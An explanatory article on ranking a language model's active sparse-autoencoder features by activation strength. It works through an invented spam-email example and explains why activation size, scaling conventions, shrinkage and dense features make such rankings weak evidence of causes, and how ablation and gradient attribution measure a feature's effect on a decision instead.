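# Ranking a Model's Active Features by Activation Strength: What the Order Does and Does Not Mean

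## What is an active feature, and how does a ranked list of them explain a decision?

An activation ranking lists the features that are active inside a neural network while it processes a particular input, strongest first. A feature is a direction in the network's internal state that tends to correspond to a pattern a person can describe, such as text in French or a mention of a bridge. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a larger model's internal state from a few features at a time. The lists are short and in plain words, so someone who wants to know why a language model gave an answer can run the input and read the top few labels as possible reasons. Whether those labels explain the answer depends on what the activation strengths measure, and therefore on how the list is produced.

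### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long row of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at each token and adds the result back to that vector. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the last word of an email can contain information from the whole email. After the final layer, the model converts the vector into logits, which are raw scores, one for each possible next token. A classifier, which sorts texts into categories, instead produces one score per category and picks the category with the highest score.

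Anyone with access to the model can print these vectors, but interpreting them is harder. Each neuron in a layer outputs a single number, and often no single kind of text explains when that number is large. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

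The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Suppose the internal state were only two numbers long and the model had to represent three features. Two of them can have perpendicular directions, say A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), but a third direction, such as C = (0.6, 0.8), cannot be perpendicular to both. If only C is present, with strength 5, the state is (3, 4), and measuring along direction A gives 3 even though A is absent. This interference is tolerable as long as most features are absent most of the time. Superposition may not be the full explanation, because Shi and colleagues point out that neurons are also polysemantic when the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. In either case, directions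 look like a better unit to study than neurons, and the problem becomes finding them.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits up the state

An SAE takes the vector x from one token at one layer and processes it in two steps. The encoder computes a number for every feature in a large fixed dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a set of weights that the SAE has learned for feature i, b and cᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The result fᵢ is the feature's activation, and the feature is active on this token if fᵢ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the state from the activations:

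x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ, the decoder direction of feature i, is a vector with as many entries as x. Within the SAE, feature i's activation is exactly the amount of dᵢ that goes into the rebuilt state. How comparable these amounts are across features depends on scaling conventions. The reconstruction error is the part of x that the sum fails to match.

The dictionary has many more features than the vector has numbers, but only a small fraction of them are active on any given token. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) work with a news classifier whose vectors have 768 numbers. Their SAE has 6,144 features, of which 8 are active on each token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 were active on an average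 token.

A preference for few active features helps decide between descriptions that rebuild the state equally well. In the toy case, the state (3, 4) is exactly 5 times C, but it is also 3 times A plus 4 times B. Preferring fewer active features means choosing the first description, which uses one feature instead of two.

There is more than one way to build in that preference. Bricken and colleagues add an L1 penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

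loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt state and λ sets how heavily activations count against the SAE. The activations in the toy case sum to 5 under one description and 7 under the other, so C wins. The penalty has a side effect, because it also rewards making C's activation a little too small. With λ = 1 the lowest loss comes at 4.5, although the true strength is 5. Partly to avoid this shrinkage, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets all others to zero. JumpReLU, the method that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose for their SAEs, learns a separate threshold for each feature and zeroes whatever falls below it, so the number of active features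 can vary from token to token.

This makes "active" partly a design decision. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models at two settings of k. At one of them, k = 50, about fifty features are active on every token, whether the token is a comma or the amount on an invoice. The feature ranked fifty-first is set to zero, however close its activation was to the fiftieth. Each SAE also covers a single layer of a single model, so a list of active features describes the model's state only at that layer, and the same text may give a rather different list a few layers later.

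### Where the labels come from

After training, an SAE's features have numbers but no names. People could name some by looking through examples, but not millions of features, so researchers use another language model to name them.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline. They run the SAE over 10 million tokens of general text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating words marked, and ask for a short description. In an example from EleutherAI, the research group most of them belong to, the marked words in two snippets are "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", which suggest a label like "idioms". To check a label, another model tries to use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts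 that don't. They estimate that labelling costs $200 per million features, which makes it cheap to label a whole dictionary.

The choice of snippets affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the strongest examples gives concise, specific labels that miss much of the feature's weaker activity, while sampling evenly from strong to weak can give labels too broad to be useful. The labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, come from several methods, and one of the site's own methods uses the strongest examples, with 24 tokens of text around the peak. These automatic labels are still a standard point of comparison. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains language models to write labels and uses Neuronpedia's as a baseline.

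The descriptions so far are based on a feature's inputs, the texts that activate it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also describes an output-based approach, which projects the feature's decoder direction onto the model's output vocabulary to see which words' logits it would raise. In the survey's example, a feature is active on a passage about cooking starch, and its direction favours words like "Food" and "foods". The two descriptions agree in this case, but agreement isn't guaranteed.

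### From one input to a ranked list

With a labelled SAE in hand, producing the list takes five steps:

1. Run the input through the model and save the vector at every token, at the layer the SAE belongs to.
2. Put each vector through the encoder and keep the features with activations above zero.
3. Combine each feature's activations across the tokens into one number, for instance by taking the maximum or the mean.
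4. Sort the features by that number and cut the list after the first k. (This k is the length of the list, separate from the k in TopK.)
5. Attach the labels.

The third step is easy to overlook. In an invented example, a model classifies a 20-token email as spam. For simplicity, only three features are active.

| Feature | Where it is active | Maximum | Mean over 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "greeting phrases" | 8.0 on one token | 8.0 | 0.4 |
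| "requests for money" | 3.0 on each of six tokens | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| "known sender" | 1.0 on each of two tokens | 1.0 | 0.1 |

For the same email and model, sorting the features by maximum activation puts the greeting first by a wide margin, while sorting by mean activation puts the request for money first.

Practice varies, and researchers mostly choose what works for the task at hand. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores text for environmental, social and governance content, notes that the maximum picks up signals present in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers than the mean. The maximum did best on two of the three topics, but using the last token's vector worked better on the environmental one. *Latent Terms* (2026), on document search, reports slightly but consistently better results from summing than from taking the maximum, probably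 because a sum preserves repeated weak evidence. For choosing training examples, *Follow the Features* (2026) prefers the last token because only its vector can draw on the full text, though its advantage over the mean was small (a combined benchmark score of 4.18 against 3.68). None of these tasks involves explaining a decision, so the results give little guidance on which version of the spam list to trust. The versions with 8.0, 3.0 and 1.0 at least match a common default, since Neuronpedia sorts its search results by each feature's highest activation on any token.

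That search is probably the easiest place to see such a list. The site runs any text a visitor enters through a model and returns the top features with their labels, drawn from a collection of some 50 million features and other vectors. Visitors can also select particular tokens and sort by the sum of activations on those. In the documentation's example, a sentence about Dickens, selecting "Great Expectations" brings up a feature that activates on "Great". *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a newer search tool that sorts by default on the number of tokens where a feature is active. For a text about the Magna Carta, it ranks "historical references" first. It can also hide the special token that marks the beginning of a text, because activations there can be high enough to obscure all the others.

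Some researchers want lists like these. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that ranks features by how they relate to a classifier's predictions and errors over a whole dataset, and tested it with five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability. Most of them asked for a view of all the features active on a given piece of text, which the tool didn't offer.

### What the model represents, and why it answered as it did

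What a model represents on an input and why it gives a particular output are separate questions. In the spam email example, the greeting feature has an activation of 8.0, the request for money 3.0 and the known sender 1.0. It is natural to infer that the greeting mattered most, perhaps more than twice as much as the request for money. That may be true, but the inference treats the two questions as one.

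The list gives fairly direct evidence of what the model represents at one layer, because the activations are the amounts from which the SAE rebuilds that layer's state. Why the model said "spam" depends on how later layers use the state to produce logits. Bricken and colleagues make this distinction when they set out what a good decomposition needs. People should be able to interpret both when a feature is active and what changing its value does downstream. Their training procedure doesn't use downstream effects, since the loss above contains only the state, the rebuilt state and a penalty, with no logits. An SAE will therefore give the greeting feature a large activation if that helps to rebuild the state, whether or not any later layer uses the feature to judge spam.

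Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction. They grade claims about features on a scale from presence in the internal state to an explanation of the computation, and warn that a network may not use a feature even if the feature has a good verbal description. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the distinction for sentiment. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, be useful for steering the model's output towards a sentiment, or play a part in the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each claim needs its own test. A feature's effect can also be easier to describe than the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. A reader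 would learn little about the feature's effect from a label based on those texts.

A case from *Qwen-Scope* shows how readily people treat a strongly active feature as the cause of a behavior. A model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its response. The team ranked the features active on the response by activation strength, found a Chinese-language feature high on the list, and took this as an interpretable explanation of the failure. The ranking alone is weak evidence for that explanation, because one would expect a Chinese-language feature to be strongly active on a response containing Chinese, whatever caused the switch. The team then got better evidence by suppressing the feature during generation, after which the language mixing went away.

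Nobody has done the equivalent for the spam email. Perhaps the greeting led the model to choose "spam". Or perhaps the model registers a greeting in almost every email, legitimate or not, and the request for money led to the decision. "Known sender" may even have counted against "spam", but its activation can't show this because activations are never negative. The list looks the same in all these cases. Telling them apart requires measuring a feature's effect on the output, such as by setting the feature to zero and seeing how far the score for "spam" falls relative to "not spam".

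## What does the size of an activation measure?

Each activation multiplies a different decoder direction, and decoder directions can differ in length. The greeting's 8.0 and the request's 3.0 are therefore not on the same scale, and the first may produce a shorter vector than the second. This applies even when the activation ranking is used only to describe the model's state, not to explain why it chose "spam".

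### Activations of different features have no common unit

Feature i adds the vector fᵢdᵢ to the rebuilt state. Pick any positive number s, multiply the activation by s and divide the decoder direction by s:

(s fᵢ)(dᵢ / s) = fᵢdᵢ

Scaling a feature's encoder weights wᵢ and offset cᵢ by a positive number s also scales its activation by s, since ReLU(sz) = s · ReLU(z). If the feature's decoder direction is divided by s, the rebuilt state and the reconstruction error stay the same. Training could just as well have produced this rescaled SAE. Any SAE with a plain ReLU encoder therefore has infinitely many counterparts that rebuild every state identically, with the same features active on the same tokens, but rank those features differently. With s = 10, "known sender" would go from 1.0 to 10.0 and top the spam list, even though the model and the email are the same.

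Comparing features therefore requires a convention, and training an SAE with an L1 penalty more or less requires one too. Without it, training could bring the penalty close to zero by making every activation tiny and every decoder direction long. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes the standard remedy, which is to hold every decoder direction at length one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary, but penalised the activation times the length of the decoder direction, fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, and used the word "activation" for that product. Under either convention, the activation is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt state, or the feature's contribution for short.

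Some tools follow none of these conventions. Quirke and colleagues drop the length constraint for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer instead of reconstructing their own input. In a TopK SAE, scale can affect which features are active, because the encoder keeps the k largest raw values across features. Even when the features within one SAE share a unit, that unit doesn't carry over to another SAE. Templeton and colleagues rescale the model's vectors before training so that their average squared length equals their number of entries. An activation of 3.0 in their SAE could mean something different from a 3.0 in an SAE trained without that step or with a different rescaling.

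In the spam example, suppose that the greeting feature's decoder direction has length 0.2 and the other two features' directions have length 1.0. Suppose we also know a high quantile of each feature's activations, which is a level the feature rarely exceeds. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Activation (maximum) | Decoder length | Contribution | High quantile | Activation ÷ quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
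| "greeting phrases" | 8.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 40 | 0.2 |
| "requests for money" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5 | 0.6 |
| "known sender" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.8 |

Sorting by raw activation puts the greeting first, sorting by contribution puts the request for money first, and sorting by relative size (the last column) puts the known sender first. Contribution and relative size both solve the problem of units, since multiplying an activation by s changes neither, but they produce different orders because they measure different things.

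The contribution measures how far a feature moves the rebuilt state. It is not exactly a share of that state, because the lengths of vectors don't simply add. For example, contributions of 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions make a vector of length 5, and contributions in opposite directions cancel. Relative size measures how strong the activation is for that feature. The known sender's 0.8 means that the feature is nearly as strong as it usually gets, even though it adds the shortest vector of the three. Relative size may be more useful than contribution for finding what is unusual about an email, but less useful for finding what the state mostly consists of.

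Relative size also depends on what the activation is divided by. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that outliers distort the obvious choice, each feature's maximum. If the greeting feature had once reached 400 on one unusual token, dividing by the maximum would give 0.02 instead of 0.2. Quantiles are more stable, and Monitor, a tool for browsing what is active inside a chatbot, uses them. The quantile should cover only tokens where the feature is active, because for a feature that is active on one token in ten thousand, the 99th percentile over all tokens is zero.

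### How training biases the sizes

The shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes is simple to calculate when only one feature is active and its decoder direction has unit length. If the feature's true strength is g and its activation is f, the loss is (g − f)² + λf, where λ is the penalty's weight. The loss is lowest at f = g − λ/2, which gives the 4.5 in the earlier toy case. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) cites a version that Wright and Sharkey derived, g − cd/2, where c is the penalty's weight and d is the number of entries in the vector. The d appears if the loss averages the squared error over the entries instead of summing it.

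Subtracting a fixed amount keeps the order but distorts the ratios. With λ = 2, true strengths of 8, 3 and 1 become 7, 2 and 0. The first is now 3.5 times the second instead of 2.7 times, and the third no longer appears in the list.

When features share dimensions, shrinkage can change the order too. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that a feature shrinks more when it shares its dimension of the internal state with more features. In its example, two features in shared dimensions shrink from 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0, while a feature with a dimension to itself doesn't shrink. If that third feature had a true strength of 0.5, it would move from last place to first.

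To measure shrinkage in trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active features fixed and searched for the activations that would best reconstruct the state. The activations tended to go up in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on size. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model with 32 known features and only 8 dimensions. The L1 activations rose by 22.5% on average and the TopK activations changed by −0.05%. Bal warns that this shrinkage matters to anyone who ranks features by size. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that shrinkage gets worse as the penalty gets stronger. Its design avoids the problem by separating the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of how strongly.

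TopK activation sizes were unbiased in Bal's test, but they weren't exact. Adjusting them reduced the reconstruction error by 64.8%, so some must have gone up and others down by amounts that cancelled out on average. Two features with similar activations in a TopK ranking could plausibly be in the wrong order.

### Features that are active on most inputs

A ranking can also fill up with features that have little to do with the particular input. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines "dense" features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these were an accident of SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions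 of the same number of ordinary features didn't have this effect, so the dense features appear to come from something in the model.

Some features track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others raise or lower the scores of words that begin with a certain letter. A model can use this information on almost every token, but it explains very little about why one email is spam and another isn't.

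Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. Activations can't be negative, so the SAE uses two features to cover the two ends of one line. Some of these pairs have no fixed meaning. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature or the other and asked a second language model which of the two the output matched. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the second model rated at most about 5% of cases unclear when its comparison examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. No single label could describe such a feature correctly, even when its activation is strong.

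*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats dense features as mergers of several features that better training should separate. The removal experiment is good evidence that the signal exists in the model, but it doesn't show that a single feature or a pair of features is the right way to divide that signal.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 128,000 features. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they made up over 30%. These percentages are based on raw activations, so they compare features fairly only where decoder directions have equal lengths.

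Zhang and Wang also tested labels by giving a language model a feature's label and asking it to rank three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. For the quarter of features with the largest average share of activation, the model got the order entirely right 61.8% of the time, against 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs, including JumpReLU. Features in the top quarter also had more near-duplicates, typically 1.64 times the average for active features. Zhang and Wang describe these features as contributing most to the model's computation, but they measured share of activation, which is not the same as contribution. Their results are a modest reason to be more careful with the labels of features that often rank high.

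### One number from many tokens

The table above used maximum activations. Multiplying the mean activations from the earlier spam table by the decoder lengths instead gives 0.08 for the greeting, 0.9 for the request and 0.1 for the known sender, so the order is now request, sender, greeting. Dividing the means by the quantiles gives 0.01, 0.18 and 0.08, and the same order. The greeting comes first by raw maximum and last by either corrected mean. (A quantile of single-token activations is a poor yardstick for a mean, though. It would be fairer to compare with the feature's mean over many other emails.)

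The maximum activation over a text is more likely to be a stray high value when the text is longer. The beginning-of-text token is a common source of such values because models often have massive activations there (a few values far larger than the rest). Quirke and colleagues leave that token out when they collect examples for labelling.

A mean favours features that are active throughout the text, including dense ones. Suppose the spam email also activates a sentence-position feature at 1.0 on all 20 tokens. Its maximum only ties with that of the known-sender feature, but its mean of 1.0 is higher than the request feature's 0.9, so it ranks first by mean. Averaging can work well when the whole text is about one subject. Templeton and colleagues tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the feature for the bridge had the highest average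 activation each time.

Some methods discard sizes when they pool activations. Quirke and colleagues describe a text classifier by Gallifant and colleagues that keeps the strongest features on each token, sums each feature over the tokens and then records only whether the sum exceeds 1. If all three spam features are kept in the first step, their sums are 8, 18 and 2, so the classifier records them identically and they can no longer be ranked.

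### What size means within one feature

Two activations of the same feature share a unit because both scale the same vector. An activation of 8.0 adds a vector twice as long as an activation of 4.0 does, but it is less clear what the doubled length represents.

One answer is that the size of an activation measures the feature's intensity. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes a definition of a linear representation on which scaling a feature's vector up or down represents the same feature at a different intensity. On this view, a larger activation for "requests for money" would mean a more insistent request. Olah isn't confident that the definition will last. The definition also describes how a representation should behave if it is linear, so it can't show that any particular feature works this way.

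Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well the labels of four features with straightforward labels fitted the texts that activated them, using about a thousand texts per feature. The labels fitted texts with strong activations very well and texts with weak activations less well. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include references to other bridges and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure is weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

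They suggest several explanations. The size may represent the model's confidence that the bridge is relevant, or how close the text is to a typical case. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. If size represents confidence, a half-strength "requests for money" feature means that the model is unsure whether the email asks for money, but if it represents typicality, the model may be quite sure that the email contains something similar, such as an invoice. We can't distinguish these two explanations by rating how well the label fits, because both predict a worse fit at low activations. Labels are also often based on the strongest examples, which may explain part of the pattern.

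*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, draws a harsher conclusion from the same graphs. In the median case where the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the rating is "irrelevant". The critique gives a by-eye estimate that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and raises the concern that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Quirke and colleagues found a similar split in a transcoder feature from a small language model. In the top 70% of its range, the feature is active inside Python documentation, and below that it is active in a wide variety of non-code text. Someone who sees its label on a list can't tell which kind of activation it refers to unless the list also gives the activation's size relative to the feature's range.

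The size of an activation seems to carry information beyond whether the feature is on. Quirke and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders whose activations could only be 0 or 1. The features became easier to describe on average, but substituting the binary versions into the model made its predictions worse. In the small model they studied most closely, some binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no apparent meaning, while no feature with ordinary activations was active on more than 10%. When they weighted the scores for ease of description by how often each feature is active, the ordinary versions did slightly better, although the binary ones did better in a single run on a larger model. They suspect that information usually held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. If so, weak activations carry information that the model uses, even when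 nobody can label it.

The size of an activation can also represent a count or a position, rather than intensity, confidence or typicality. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models whose connections are mostly zero, which makes their internal units easier to follow. One unit in a model that processes code has three meaningful activation levels, which correspond to being outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The activations of other units grow steadily through the text, which helps the model attend more to recent tokens. The paper also argues that a full explanation of a feature has to account for how strongly it is active, or claim that the strength doesn't matter.

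Even an activation of zero is hard to interpret. Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 short snippets for those clearly about the concepts in three feature labels. The features were inactive on most of the relevant snippets, including a passage on Angkor Wat that Claude had rated 9 out of 10 for relevance to monuments and popular tourist destinations. Other features, often with narrower meanings, were active on some of the snippets where these three were not. So if "requests for money" had been absent from the spam list, that wouldn't have shown that the model had failed to detect the request.

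### The case for size

Templeton and colleagues still think the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and don't expect very weak ones to mean much. They observed that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

A reply to the LessWrong critique defends size on similar grounds. It accepts that people shouldn't interpret a feature by its strongest examples alone, but argues, without giving data, that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. It also proposes weighting activations by size instead of counting them equally, which can make a large difference. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on each of 90 tokens that don't fit its label and 30 on each of 10 tokens that do. The label fits 10% of the activations by count, but 77% when they are weighted by size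 (300 of 390).

For a single feature, a larger activation should have a larger effect. Setting the feature to zero removes exactly its contribution from the rebuilt state, and this change is smaller when the activation is smaller. If later layers respond to small changes roughly in proportion, half the activation has about half the effect.

The argument is weaker when comparing different features, because later layers may be much more sensitive to one direction than to another. Sun and colleagues describe a part of Gemma's residual stream that accounts for much of the vector's length but has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. About 40% of the dense features at the layer they examined align with this part. Removing one pair of these features did change how spread out the model's predictions were. But such a feature can make a long contribution, and rank high even after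 the correction for decoder length, while doing little directly to favour one answer over another.

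## How can a feature's effect on a decision be measured?

The most direct way to measure a feature's effect on a decision is ablation, which means setting the feature to zero and running the rest of the model again. Attribution estimates the result of ablation with less computation.

### Ablation step by step

For the spam email, ablating "requests for money" takes five steps:

1. Choose an answer and an alternative, here "spam" and "not spam". Suppose the model's scores for them are 4.0 and 3.0, so the logit difference is 1.0.
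2. Choose a token where the feature is active, here one where its activation is 3.0.
3. Set that activation to zero and leave the rest of the state alone.
4. Run the later layers on the changed state and calculate the logit difference again.
5. Subtract the new difference from the old one.

If m(x) is the logit difference that results from state x, then:

ablation effect of feature i = m(x) − m(x − fᵢdᵢ)

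If the new difference is −0.2, the effect is 1.2, and removing this one feature has switched the model from preferring "spam" to slightly preferring "not spam". A negative effect would mean that removing the feature makes the difference larger, so the feature counted against "spam". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order, so a feature that supports the answer gets a negative number.

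Some features work against the model's answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word. Setting one feature to zero raised this to 0.403. Setting another to zero barely changed it, although that edit changed the model's state four times as much. They picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

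### Keeping the reconstruction error in place

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If e is the reconstruction error, the model's actual state is:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + e

A natural way to remove a feature is to set its activation to zero, decode the remaining features and pass the result to the later layers. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this also removes the error e, so the measured effect combines the effects of removing the feature and removing the error. The error can be large. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained left up to 35% of the variance in the model's state unexplained.

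Suppose swapping in the rebuilt state, with all three features included, lowers the spam email's logit difference from 1.0 to 0.3. Removing the greeting as well lowers it to −0.1. Comparing −0.1 with the original 1.0 would give the greeting an effect of 1.1, but 0.7 of that comes from leaving out the reconstruction error. The same 0.7 would be added to every other feature's effect, so a feature that slightly opposed "spam" could appear to support it.

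The solution is to add the reconstruction error back. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes encoding the state, zeroing the chosen features, decoding, and adding the original error before running the later layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) more directly subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream. The two methods are equivalent because both remove only the chosen features' contributions.

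### Zero or average

Ablation compares the actual activation with a baseline, which so far has been zero. Zero is a natural choice for most SAE features, because they are inactive on most tokens, but less so for a feature that is active in nearly every email. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that setting units to zero is simple but may put the model in states unlike its normal ones. The common alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many inputs.

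The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Suppose the greeting feature has an activation of 8.0, it averages 6.0 on the greeting of an ordinary email, and each unit adds 0.05 to the logit difference. With a baseline of zero, all 8.0 units count, and the effect of the feature being active at all is 0.4. If the baseline is the average instead, only the extra 2.0 units count, and the effect of the feature being stronger than usual is 0.1.

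With a mean baseline, an inactive feature can also have an effect. If legitimate emails often activate a feature for order numbers and this email doesn't, the missing order number may have helped the "spam" verdict. A baseline of zero misses this evidence because it gives every inactive feature an effect of exactly zero.

Marks and colleagues replace a feature's activation with zero when they have only one input to explain. When they have a matched pair of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they replace the activation on one input with its value on the other. The OpenAI study *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses the feature's average activation over a large set of prompts.

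### Attribution as an estimate of ablation

Ablation requires a separate run for every active feature at every token. With an SAE that keeps 50 features per token, a 20-token email would require 1,000 runs. Attribution requires one ordinary run and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training.

The gradient ∇m(x) is a vector with as many entries as the state, and each entry gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as that entry of the state changes. For a small change δ to the state, a first-order Taylor expansion gives:

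m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ

Ablating feature i means choosing δ = −fᵢdᵢ. Substituting this and rearranging gives:

m(x) − m(x − fᵢdᵢ) ≈ fᵢ (∇m(x) · dᵢ)

The left side is the ablation effect and the right side is the attribution. The dot product ∇m(x) · dᵢ is the output's sensitivity to the feature, or how much the logit difference changes per unit of activation. All features at a token share one gradient, so after the backward pass, each extra feature requires only a dot product and a multiplication. A mean baseline uses fᵢ minus its average in place of fᵢ.

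Marks and colleagues warn that software that calculates the error as x minus the rebuilt state will normally let the error change when a feature changes. The change in the error then cancels the change in the rebuilt state, so every gradient is zero. They avoid this by treating the error as a constant.

Attribution also solves the problem of units. If a feature's activation is multiplied by s and its decoder direction is divided by s, the sensitivity is divided by s too:

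(s fᵢ)(∇m(x) · dᵢ / s) = fᵢ (∇m(x) · dᵢ)

All attributions are therefore in units of the logit difference, whatever the lengths of the decoder directions. But they don't correct for shrinkage. If an L1 penalty has made an activation 20% too small, its attribution is also 20% too small.

### The spam email again

Suppose a backward pass gives the following sensitivities, each at a token where the feature reaches its maximum activation:

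| Feature | Activation | Sensitivity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "greeting phrases" | 8.0 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| "requests for money" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "known sender" | 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Ranking the features by size of effect reverses the activation ranking. "Known sender" has the weakest activation but the largest effect, and it counts against the spam verdict. If the estimates are accurate, removing it would raise the logit difference from 1.0 to 3.0, making the model more confident that the email is spam.

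Rescaling the known-sender feature by 10 would put it at the top of the activation ranking, but its sensitivity would become −0.2 and its attribution would still be −2.0.

An effect ranking needs a rule for handling positive and negative effects. Sorting by absolute size shows what mattered most in either direction, and puts "known sender" first. For someone who wants the reasons for "spam", it is better to sort from most positive to most negative, which puts "requests for money" first and "known sender" last. If the list showed only absolute sizes, a known sender would look like a reason to call the email spam.

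A ranking by effect also needs a rule for handling multiple tokens, as an activation ranking does. Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all tokens when their inputs don't follow a common template. If the sensitivities in the table applied at every token where the features are active, the totals would be 0.4, 7.2 and −4.0, and "requests for money" would have the largest effect. But a feature's effect can vary a lot between tokens. In two examples from Templeton and colleagues, ablating the feature mattered at only some of the tokens where it was active. For simplicity, each feature in the spam example affects the answer at only one token, so the table gives the totals.

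### Where the estimate fails

The Taylor estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the activation moves from its actual value to the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example where this fails, which amounts to the curve 1 − e^(−5z), rising steeply from zero and then flattening out. At z = 1, setting z to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but the gradient there is only 0.034, so the estimate misses about 97% of the effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the same warning about the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. For example, a request for money could be so blatant that weakening it slightly would change nothing, even though removing it would reverse the verdict.

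Measuring the decision as a probability adds another plateau. With two categories and a logit difference of 7, the probability of "spam" is 0.999. If one feature accounts for the whole difference, removing it lowers the probability to 0.5, but its attribution in terms of probability is only about 0.006. Using the logit difference avoids this plateau, but not the ones inside the network.

*AtP* (2024), a study of attribution estimates, identifies two failure modes that make influential components look unimportant. One involves saturated attention, where small changes hardly affect which tokens the model attends to. Marks and colleagues found the estimates generally good for SAE features in a small model, but too low in the early layers. If researchers use attribution to choose which features to check, they may never check the ones it underestimates.

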